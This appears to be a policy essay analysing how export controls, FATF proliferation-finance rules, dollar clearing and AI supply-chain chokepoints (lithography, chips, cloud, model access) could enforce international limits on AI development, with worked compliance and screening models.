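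China's most important chokepoint is in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

| Announced | What China restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
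| December 2024 | Exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Ban suspended until January 27, 2027; licensing rules and the ban on sales to the US military remain |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force; exporters need a license for each case |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology and battery materials, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

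The rule on foreign products came closest to American practice. It was China's first attempt to control rare-earth products made abroad, and it would have applied to sales between two foreign companies if the goods contained Chinese rare earths. The United States has long claimed similar authority over foreign semiconductors made with American technology.

Refining fits Farrell and Newman's theory better than mining does, because refineries stand between many mines and many magnet makers, much as New York's banks stand between foreign banks, while a mine just sells its own ore. Licensing could also give Beijing something like a panopticon effect, since an official who has to approve a sale can ask who the buyer is and what it plans to make.

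China announced the October controls on rare earths a few weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. After the meeting, China suspended them for a year, and the United States in turn suspended a new rule that extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. The United States therefore changed a policy as well as suffering economic damage, but the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs, and it is difficult to say how much the rare earth controls contributed to the change.

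This power may be harder for China to keep than power over dollars has been for the United States. A manufacturer can store rare earths for a year or more, but a bank can't store payments in advance. Other countries can also build refineries, though this is slow and expensive, and a single new plant can serve customers without waiting for the rest of the world to join. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Drezner judges that this weakened China's leverage in the long run. According to the price index, reducing the share that China controls from 90 to 80 percent would remove about two-fifths of the extra cost of a cutoff if rare earths had an elasticity of 3.

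The threat is still useful for now. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to end, China extended it by only two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Later that month, China similarly extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other materials. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institution, told VOA that the new dates roughly match the end of the tariff truce and that China had not given up its system of controls. Beijing can reinstate the suspended measures in January if the talks fail.

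## Proliferation-finance rules as a model for monitoring technology purchases

Banks usually know less about a purchase than the officials who license China's rare-earth exports, but governments still ask them to help stop purchases for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Paying for these purchases is one form of proliferation financing, which means providing funds or financial services for weapons of mass destruction. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the main international standards against it. OFAC cited FATF's warnings about Iran when it ended the U-turn exemption.

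### Why countries follow FATF

The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 38 member countries and territories, and nine regional bodies apply its standards in most of the rest of the world. The standards are recommendations, not a treaty, and FATF can't fine a government or close a bank's accounts.

FATF relies on inspections and publicity. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other governments grade a country's laws against each recommendation, then judge how well the system works in practice. Powerful members are evaluated the same way. FATF adopted an evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

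FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their problems by set dates. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) named 22 in February. Two joined and two left in June, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and four more left in October, so 18 remain. The black list is Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as ending correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, but asks only for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

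Côte d'Ivoire was on FATF's grey list for two years. It improved its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and prosecuted more money laundering cases before FATF removed it in October 2026. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) explains that foreign banks may examine payments from a grey-listed country more closely, which makes the payments slower and more expensive.

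National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out that FATF doesn't require extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country. But banks may de-risk anyway, so governments with no treaty duty still have a practical reason to comply: protecting their banks' correspondent accounts. It is hard to tell how strong this reason is, because many countries on the list have other problems that deter foreign banks.

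The threat of losing foreign accounts works poorly on a country that has few left. In October 2026, FATF was still calling on Iran to criminalize terrorist financing and set up a system for freezing assets, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

### Freezing the assets of listed people

FATF added proliferation financing to its standards in 2012, as the British think tank RUSI recounts in *Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing*. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organizations that the UN Security Council has listed over weapons of mass destruction. Countries are legally obliged to do this because Security Council sanctions bind all UN members, and FATF checks whether they comply.

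In October 2020, FATF extended Recommendation 1, its general rule on assessing risk, to proliferation-finance sanctions (FATF 2020). Countries and their banks must now assess how someone might break or evade the asset freezes, and take steps to prevent it. A bank in Singapore, for example, should consider whether a shipping company could be a front for a listed North Korean firm, even if the company isn't listed itself.

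Banks still have to assess only the risk that a listed person will get money. According to FATF's guidance, the standard leaves out other duties in UN resolutions, including those in Resolution 1540 of 2004. That resolution requires countries to control exports of weapons-related goods and the financing of those exports, so it comes much closer to a rule about technology purchases.

The Security Council determines which names Recommendation 7 covers. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) explains that the UN's asset freezes over Iran's nuclear program expired in October 2023, leaving North Korea as the only country covered by the recommendation. The Iranian names came back under it when UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. This probably changed little for American and European banks, whose governments had kept their own sanctions on many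 of the same Iranians. It should matter more in countries that enforce only UN lists. Russia and China deny that the sanctions lawfully returned, so they might not order their banks to freeze the assets of those listed.

### Better laws than results

Evaluators test how well countries apply these sanctions in practice under a heading called Immediate Outcome 11. FATF's ratings as of April 2025 cover 194 countries and territories:

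| | FATF members (38) | Others (156) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws meet all or most of Recommendation 7 | 71% | 50% | 54% |
| High or substantial effectiveness | 45% | 10% | 16% |

About half the world's countries have roughly the right laws, but few can show that they use them well. FATF members, which include most of the big financial centers, do much better than the rest, though more than half of them still fall short. The evaluations span roughly a decade, so some of the ratings are old.

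Many countries have also made little progress on the 2020 requirement. Nearly half of those that answered FATF's questionnaire had not determined whether they had weaknesses that weapons programs could exploit, and six others concluded that they had none.

North Korea has lost some of its access to foreign banks. The number of countries hosting its bankers has fallen from 14 to four since 2016. But more than 50 of its banking representatives were still working abroad in mid-2024, and those in Russia and a neighboring country had helped move hundreds of millions of dollars since the start of 2023.

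### Why goods are harder to check than names

In a case France reported to FATF, a machine tool passed through three European countries and one in the Middle East in 2020 before reaching Iran. The paperwork was changed along the way to hide the rest of the journey. If none of the companies was on a sanctions list, a bank could have processed every payment without seeing anything wrong.

A bank can usually check a name using the payment message and a sanctions list. Common names produce false matches, but comparing birth dates or passport numbers can rule most of them out. To apply a rule about goods, the bank has to know what the item is, whether it exceeds a technical limit, who will use it, and for what purpose. FATF notes that wire transfers typically contain little information about a payment's purpose.

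Name checks also depend on an up-to-date list. The Security Council has not added any North Korean names for years, and the UN expert panel that investigated sanctions violations closed in 2024. Many countries had relied on the panel's reports to assess their own risks.

Banks learn more when they finance a sale. Under a letter of credit, the seller must give the bank documents such as an invoice, which describes the goods, and a bill of lading, which shows where the ship is taking them. But in most trade the seller ships on open account, and the buyer pays later by ordinary transfer. The bank then sees no shipping documents unless it asks for them.

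| | Payment message | Letter-of-credit papers | Seller's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paying | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| What the goods are | Seldom | A description, often general | Exact model and quantity |
| Who is supposed to use them | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Where they really end up | No | No | Only if the seller checks later |

The documents can also be false or too vague. FATF gives the example of missile parts disguised as industrial machinery. If an invoice lists "server equipment, 40 units", a bank clerk needs the exact model to tell whether the servers contain restricted AI chips, and even then can't know where they will be in six months.

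FATF revised Recommendation 16, its standard on payment messages, in June 2025. By the end of 2030, larger cross-border payments should carry more consistent information about the sender and recipient, and banks should have better ways to check that the recipient's details match the account. The changes should make names more reliable, but they don't require anyone to describe what the payer is buying.

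### What American officials ask of banks

US export rules forbid anyone, including a bank, to finance a sale they know violates the rules. The Commerce Department, which runs most American export controls, has worked with FinCEN to get banks to look for violations. FATF describes two of their joint alerts. One, from 2022, summarized the restrictions on Russia and Belarus, listed goods of concern, and described warning signs. The other, from November 2023, covered evasion of export controls worldwide. Each gave banks a code to include in suspicious activity reports so that investigators could find the relevant ones.

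Banks have used the Russian code more often, mainly because the restrictions on Russia are broader and easier to recognize in a payment. When most electronics sales to a country are suspect, a bank can identify many suspect payments from the country alone. A rule that covered a few models of AI chip and only some buyers in each country would be much harder for a bank to apply.

Banks also find more when the authorities tell them whom to look for. TracFin, France's financial intelligence unit, investigated a businessman whose companies bought electronic components that ended up with a sanctioned Russian group. Banks responded to its "call for vigilance" about him and his companies by reporting suspicious payments, and the investigation led to a freeze of €1 million in assets. In a Canadian case, the police gave that country's financial intelligence unit the name of an electronics company,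 and the unit analyzed bank reports and identified suspects the police hadn't known about.

### One real alert in 1,100

Such tips are valuable because illicit purchases are probably a tiny share of all payments. Suppose banks screen 10 million electronics payments a year, and 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are for advanced chips the buyer isn't allowed to have. The screening software flags 90 percent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones. These numbers are all assumed for illustration.

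The software catches 90 illicit payments, but it also flags 99,999 lawful ones. Only about 1 alert in 1,100 is real. In general, the probability that a flagged payment is illicit is

$$P = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)},$$

where $b$ is the share of all payments that are illicit, $s$ is the share of illicit payments that the software flags, and $f$ is the share of lawful payments that it wrongly flags.

| Assumptions | Illicit payments flagged | Lawful payments flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
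|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Software catches every illicit payment | 100 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Software wrongly flags only 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Banks screen only 100,000 risky payments, including all 100 illicit ones | 90 | 999 | 1 in 12 |

Catching every illicit payment barely improves the result, because almost all the alerts come from lawful payments. Reducing false alerts helps far more, as does starting with a smaller and riskier group, which a tip lets banks do. The result in the last row is optimistic because it holds only if the group includes every illicit payment.

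At half an hour each, the 100,089 alerts would take about 50,000 hours to review, or a year's work for 25 people. Large banks could afford that between them, but an employee who has only the payment message may not be able to tell real alerts from false ones. Thousands of lawful buyers would have to wait for their payments to go through, and some banks would probably drop customers who kept setting off alerts.

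Information from another source would help much more than a second look at the same message. Suppose an export office checks the flagged payments against the seller's records, and its check also catches 90 percent of illicit sales and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful ones. If the two checks err independently, both will flag 81 illicit payments and about 1,000 lawful ones. About 1 in 13 of the remaining alerts would then be real, though the second check would miss nine illicit purchases that the first caught.

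Real buyers would also try to avoid the screen. FATF's warning signs include several smaller payments from one foreign account to similar suppliers, which could be one large purchase split into parts. The 90 percent catch rate might fall once smugglers learned which patterns the software flagged.

### What an AI version would need

A similar system for AI chips would still need a list of prohibited end users, because banks are best at checking names. The main financial centers would have to agree on the list. In the French case, OFAC had sanctioned the businessman and his companies but the EU had not, and FATF warned that such differences could let money escape. No Security Council resolution requires countries to freeze the assets of people who break AI limits, so governments would need another legal basis.

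If few companies have a good reason to buy advanced chips in bulk, governments could list approved buyers instead of banned ones and investigate large orders from anyone else. A large order from a new front company would then be investigated even if nobody knew who really owned it. But whoever controlled the list would have a lot of power over who could develop AI.

The agreement would have to define the restricted goods in a way that banks and customs officers could apply. An engineer might understand a limit on computing performance, but a bank would need a list of product models, which officials would have to update as new chips came out. A broad category such as "servers" would be easier to recognize, but it would produce far more false alerts.

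Officials would also need data from sellers. Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 500 AI servers, and the seller records a data center there as the destination. The company's bank sees that the money came from a month-old firm in Hong Kong. Either record could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a visit to the data center.

Governments could connect these records by giving each licensed sale a number that the buyer must include in the payment order. The bank could then check the payer and the amount against the license without knowing anything about chips. An illicit buyer might leave out the number and describe the payment as something else, so sellers would have to refuse any payment without the number.

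Countries could evaluate each other's enforcement as they do in FATF, although judging by FATF's ratings, this would probably improve laws sooner than results. A prohibited user could also rent computing power from a cloud company abroad instead of buying chips. No goods would cross a border, and the payment would look like any other cloud bill. The system would therefore have to treat cloud companies as sellers and make them report their large customers.

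## Which features of dollar clearing the AI supply chain shares

Governments that wanted to enforce limits on AI could threaten to cut a violator's suppliers off from dollars, much as the Treasury threatens banks that serve Iran. They could also look for companies in AI's own supply chain that developers depend on the way foreign banks depend on New York.

### Dollar sanctions on a violator's suppliers

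Suppose a government secretly trains a larger model than an agreement allows, and buys its servers through a distributor in Kuala Lumpur. The distributor's bank probably needs a dollar account in New York, as do the server maker's banks and any lender that finances the data center. Each has the same reason to refuse the business as Bank of China had for refusing Carrie Lam's salary.

The threat would work less well on the distributor if the company had been set up for this one deal, because it would have no other business to lose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research institute that tracks AI, suggests that smuggled chips can sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, reselling a $100 million order would bring in $50 million to $100 million in profit before other costs, which is plenty of incentive for such a company.

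Dollar sanctions would have little effect on a state-funded domestic project, because the state can pay its engineers, builders and power stations in its own currency through its own banks. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, which a Chinese buyer can pay for in yuan. But it has only 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest known AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

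Imported parts are easier to cut off. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Foreign memory makers have large international businesses to protect, so the threat of losing dollar accounts could make them refuse to supply Huawei. That would slow the project's growth, but the state would keep the chips it already had.

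### Five possible hubs

A lithography machine prints tiny circuit patterns on silicon. Chip factories use these machines to make processors that companies such as Nvidia design. Cloud companies put the processors in data centers and rent out the computing power. AI developers use that power to train models, then sell access to the models. The table compares each step with dollar clearing, and its substitution times are rough judgments.

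| | Concentration | Jurisdiction | What the operator can see | Time to find a substitute | When access needs renewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing | Ten banks have 77% of network centrality | United States | Names and amounts, if the sender is honest | Months for a worse route | With every payment |
| Lithography machines | Only ASML sells the most advanced type | Netherlands; the US also claims authority | Who bought each machine, and often where it is | Many years | When a machine needs service or parts |
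| Advanced chip fabrication | A few companies, led by Taiwan's TSMC | Mainly Taiwan; the US also claims authority | The customer and the chip's design | Years | With every new batch |
| AI chips | Nvidia leads; Huawei makes under 4% as much computing power | United States | The first buyer | Years, for similar quantities | Never, once delivered |
| Cloud services | Five American companies own 71% of AI computing power | United States and the data center's host country | The account and how much it uses | Weeks if another provider is willing; about two years to build a very large data center | Continuously |
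| Access to models | A few developers, mostly American, have the best models | Mainly the United States | The account and its queries | None, if an older open model will do | With every query |

The 71 percent figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. It overstates their control over chip rental because it includes chips they use themselves.

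Lithography is the most concentrated step, but the United States doesn't control it alone. ASML is Dutch, and China will provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Washington claims authority over some foreign-made tools through rules such as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. The Match Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would have American officials negotiate with allies and then impose controls on their companies' sales.

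An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission. Servicing is the part of the lithography business that most resembles a correspondent account, because customers need it repeatedly. But a machine without service would fail gradually, and the chips it had already made would keep working.

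A chip factory needs the design to make a chip, so it can see much more than a bank processing a payment for "server equipment". BIS rules require factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless there is good reason to think otherwise. In November 2026, BIS made that presumption harder to overcome for designers with links to China and several other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

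These dependencies are weakest for China, the country most likely to matter. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could build every part of its AI supply chain at home, but rates China as a leader at every step, including chip design. A middle-sized country would find a cutoff much harder to survive, but is less likely to train the world's most powerful models.

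### Cutting off service and compelling disclosure

Cloud services and access to models are the closest matches to dollar clearing because the customer needs the provider's constant cooperation. A government still needs legal power to use them as hubs. American law has separate powers for cutting off a customer and for obtaining its data. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) links the first to the chokepoint effect and the second to the panopticon effect.

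The US government can cut off a customer through sanctions, mostly under IEEPA, or through export controls under the Export Control Reform Act. Export controls can apply to a named company, a country, a use or a nationality. Officials can get data through the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over what they hold abroad in response to a warrant or similar order. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel providers to secretly help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection under existing approvals can continue into 2027.

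Suppose American officials suspect that a foreign company is training a forbidden model on servers it rents from Microsoft in Sweden. An export-control order could make Microsoft stop the service without revealing what the customer had been doing. A court order for data might reveal it, but the training could continue in the meantime. If the customer held the encryption key, Microsoft might be able to hand over only encrypted files and some records of the account's activity.

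The United States tried cutting off access to AI models in June 2026. After reports of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable, but complied by disabling both models for everyone. Commerce later reversed the order. Chavez points out that the order had no specified target and affected allies too. It was far less precise than a Section 311 measure against one bank.

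The episode shows that the government can stop access to a model, but a determined violator would have other options. It could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, though the gap may differ in other fields. Customers can also keep some of what they get from a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China accused China of using both distillation and chip smuggling (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*).

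According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China's two main sources of computing power are domestic companies and rentals abroad. BIS restricted these rentals with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or another listed country, or to its foreign subsidiary.

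The limit is low, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million. The rule also covers some chips that customers installed earlier. A data center that already served such a company above the limit had 90 days to get a license.

The rule uses the threat of a cutoff to get information. An exporter has to keep records of how the foreign data center's operator checks who owns its customers. If the operator can't or won't explain this, the exporter has to treat the sale as suspect. American banks question foreign banks about their customers in a similar way. The rule has the same weakness as those checks, since a Chinese developer could rent computing power through an intermediary that hides who is paying.

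BIS may not have the power to do all this. It previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, but Congress never passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether current law supports every part of the rule. The United States clearly has jurisdiction over the big cloud companies, but its institutions for using them as a hub are much newer than OFAC.

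The Treasury is already involved in controlling AI chip exports. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, warns that the rule may affect companies that finance data centers as well as those that run them.

### A delivered chip keeps working

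The greatest difference between AI and dollar payments is that a bank needs its correspondent for every new payment, while a data center can keep using the chips it already has. If the United States stops selling chips to a country, the country's stock shrinks only as those chips fail.

Suppose a state has 100 units of computing power, gets no new chips, and loses 9 percent of its chips a year. Meanwhile the computing power that leading developers use to train their best models grows fivefold each year, the trend since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If $d$ is the share of chips lost each year and $g$ is the growth factor elsewhere, the state's position relative to the leaders after $t$ years, as a share of what it was at the start, is

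$$R_t = \left(\frac{1-d}{g}\right)^t.$$

After one year the state has 91 units, so its position has fallen to $0.91/5$, or 18 percent of what it was. The last column of the table uses a slower growth rate, the 2.5-fold annual increase in the total computing power of AI chips sold.

| Years after the cutoff | Computing power left | Relative position if the leaders grow fivefold | Relative position if they grow 2.5-fold |
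|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | 83% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

Almost all of the relative decline comes from the leaders' growth. If no chips failed, the state would still fall to 20 percent of its former position after a year. If the leaders stopped growing, perhaps because an agreement limited them too, the state would be at 91 percent.

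The cutoff therefore penalizes a state heavily in a race but does little to stop it from building something dangerous. If 80 units are enough to train a forbidden model, the state can still train it two years later. Better software could weaken the cutoff further. If the same chips could do twice as much useful training each year, the 91 units remaining after one year would do the work of 182.

The 9 percent is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates it from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s, when 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted the work. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the number of chips, or about 9 percent over a year. But Lockwood, who lists the same faults, counts interruptions to the training run, not chips that Meta threw away. Some of the chips may have worked again after a restart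 or repair, so permanent losses could be much lower. They could also rise as the chips get older. Tom's Hardware cites an unnamed Google architect who expected heavily used chips to last only one to three years.

Commercial owners often retire chips before they fail. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an old one can cost more to run than its work is worth. A cut-off state can't buy the newer chips and may not care about profit, so it would probably keep the old ones running.

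Smuggling can more than replace the chips that fail. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 480,000 during that year. If 9 percent failed each year, China would lose 180,000. Even if it lost every other source of chips, smuggling at the same rate would increase its stock by 300,000, or 15 percent, in a year. Once a chip has been smuggled in, the buyer can use it for years, whereas a sanctioned bank has to get each payment past its correspondents.

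### Chip export controls as a trial

American controls on AI chips for China are the closest thing to a test of these ideas. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, also with a very wide range.

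Epoch AI checked its estimate in two ways. It added up publicly alleged diversions and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated the number of sellers in China's gray market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on a guess about how much activity reporters and investigators missed.

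Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but no bank could have found it from payment messages.

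Counting the chips would not take many staff. If Megaspeed's 136,000 processors were in servers of eight, five inspectors who each checked 200 servers a day could check all 17,000 in 17 days. Tracing missing chips is much harder, because the records are in several countries and don't always match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

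Commerce relies on companies to do much of this work, as the Treasury relies on banks. Under the November rule, suppliers that use an exemption for American-owned customers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries must report each month what they shipped and to whom. Data center operators have had far less time than banks to build compliance departments and, so far, less reason to fear a fine.

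Congress may also require checks on where exported AI chips end up. The Chip Security Act was part of the same defense package as the Match Act in early December. It would give Commerce up to a year to require a way of checking that exported AI chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could choose among inspections, company statements and signals from the chip.

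Such a signal can work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server, using an answer that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in southern Malaysia gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China. A slower answer is inconclusive because the network may be busy, and no answer could mean smuggling or an unplugged cable.

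The industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use software that can track the chips' location. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but smugglers may still find ways to defeat it.

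Rehman objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for by moving servers, rather than requiring surprise ones. Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal who was using a chip in an approved data center or what they were training, and it wouldn't disable a chip that had reached China. To make chips more like correspondent accounts, manufacturers would have to build them to stop working without regular authorization. That would also give whoever granted the authorization enormous power over every lawful buyer.

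Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on hardware, because smuggling is profitable and developers can get more from the chips they have by improving their software, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It proposes combining limits on large-scale computing with checks on cloud customers and controls on who can use advanced models, and argues that a violator would find it much harder to get around all three at once.

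The software objection is strong if the controls aim to keep a country below a fixed level of capability, but weaker if they aim to keep a lead, because developers with more chips can use many of the same improvements. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI. The controls probably helped to create that gap, but American companies also spent far more, and Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20. Washington also kept changing which chips it would allow, so a steady policy might have more effect than this record suggests.

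## Using hub power to enforce an agreement that also binds its holder

The United States can cut AI developers off from dollars, and in many cases from chips and cloud services too. Most of the leading developers are also based there. If the United States joined an agreement to limit AI development, it would be the country best able to punish violations by others, while also being one of the countries most able to violate the agreement itself.

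Suppose a company in Shenzhen and a company in San Francisco each train a model above the agreed size. The US Treasury could threaten the banks that serve the Shenzhen company's suppliers. China could not do the same to the San Francisco company, whose banks are American and clear their own dollars. The US government could punish the San Francisco company under American law, but it might have approved the training or even paid for it.

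### What makes a state comply

Let $B$ be what a state gains by violating an agreement, $G$ the cost of the punishment, and $p$ the chance that a violator suffers it. Let $R$ be the punishment the state expects to suffer even if it complies. Violating is worth $B - pG$ and complying is worth $-R$, so the state complies if

$$pG > B + R.$$

If a compliant state faces the same punishment with probability $q$, then $R = qG$, and the condition becomes

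$$(p-q)\,G > B.$$

A harsher punishment therefore helps only to the extent that violators are more likely to suffer it than compliant states. The table uses invented numbers, with $B = 20$ and $p$ = 60 percent.

| Threat | $G$ | $q$ | $pG$ | $B+R$ | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with certain relief | 100 | 0% | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| Severe, with doubtful relief | 100 | 50% | 60 | 70 | No |
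| More severe, with doubtful relief | 150 | 50% | 90 | 95 | No |
| Mild, with fairly reliable relief | 50 | 10% | 30 | 25 | Yes |

A punishment of 50 works here. If relief were as doubtful as in the middle rows, a punishment of 150 would fail, and it would have to exceed 200 to work.

For the United States, dollar sanctions add nothing to $pG$, because nobody else can impose them. The United States would comply only if it saw little to gain from violating or feared some other penalty. Its freedom to cheat also makes others less likely to comply, since a government that expects to fall behind a cheating rival has more to gain from cheating too. If a government thinks advanced AI would give it a decisive military lead, $B$ could be too large for any economic penalty to outweigh.

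$R$ is hard to measure, but Washington probably raised other governments' estimates of it in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its best models. The order cut off allies that had broken no agreement. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), some trusted partners got an exemption for the more specialized model on June 26, and international access to the more widely used one returned on July 1.

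Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held that month, reports that foreign reactions focused more on America's "kill switch" than on what the models could do, and that other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The memo reflects specialists' views. The workshop met while the block was still in place, so this mistrust may have faded a little since.

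### Relief and snapback in the Iran deal

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the United States and other powers lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016. Iran's oil exports recovered strongly, but most large European banks still avoided business with Iran. The United States had kept its primary sanctions, so Iran still couldn't clear ordinary payments in New York.

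Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London in May 2016 to encourage lawful business with Iran. Stuart Levey, the chief legal officer of HSBC, publicly replied that the bank had no intention of doing any. Levey had previously run the Treasury office that designed many of the sanctions, and HSBC was still under the deferred prosecution agreement it had signed in 2012. The bank could see little reason to rely on Kerry's encouragement when other officials could still punish it.

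Iran was therefore bearing part of the punishment while it complied. In May 2018 the United States left the deal, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits, and $R$ rose much closer to $G$. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in steps from mid-2019. The inequality predicts this, and the delay would make sense if Iran was waiting to see whether Europe could replace the lost trade. But Iran may also have wanted something to bargain with, and we can't separate these motives from one case.

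The deal had an unusual procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. The Security Council normally has to vote to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under snapback, any participant could notify the Council of a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because the only vote was on continuing the relief.

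The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but most of the Council rejected its claim that it was still a participant after leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it successfully in August 2025. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on September 28.

Snapback raises both $p$, because a violator's friends can't block the punishment, and $q$, because a single hostile participant can end the relief. It couldn't be used against the United States for leaving the deal in 2018, because there were no sanctions on Washington to restore, and Iran's remedy under the deal was to stop keeping its own commitments.

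### How many states should decide

Sharing the decision to punish can make relief more reliable. Suppose each state on a panel votes to punish a violator 80 percent of the time and a compliant state 20 percent of the time, and the votes are independent. With $B$ still 20, the voting rule determines how severe the punishment must be.

| Who can impose the punishment | $p$ | $q$ | $G$ must exceed |
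|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 80% | 20% | 33 |
| Any one of three states | 99% | 49% | 40 |
| All three together | 51% | 1% | 40 |
| A majority of three | 90% | 10% | 25 |

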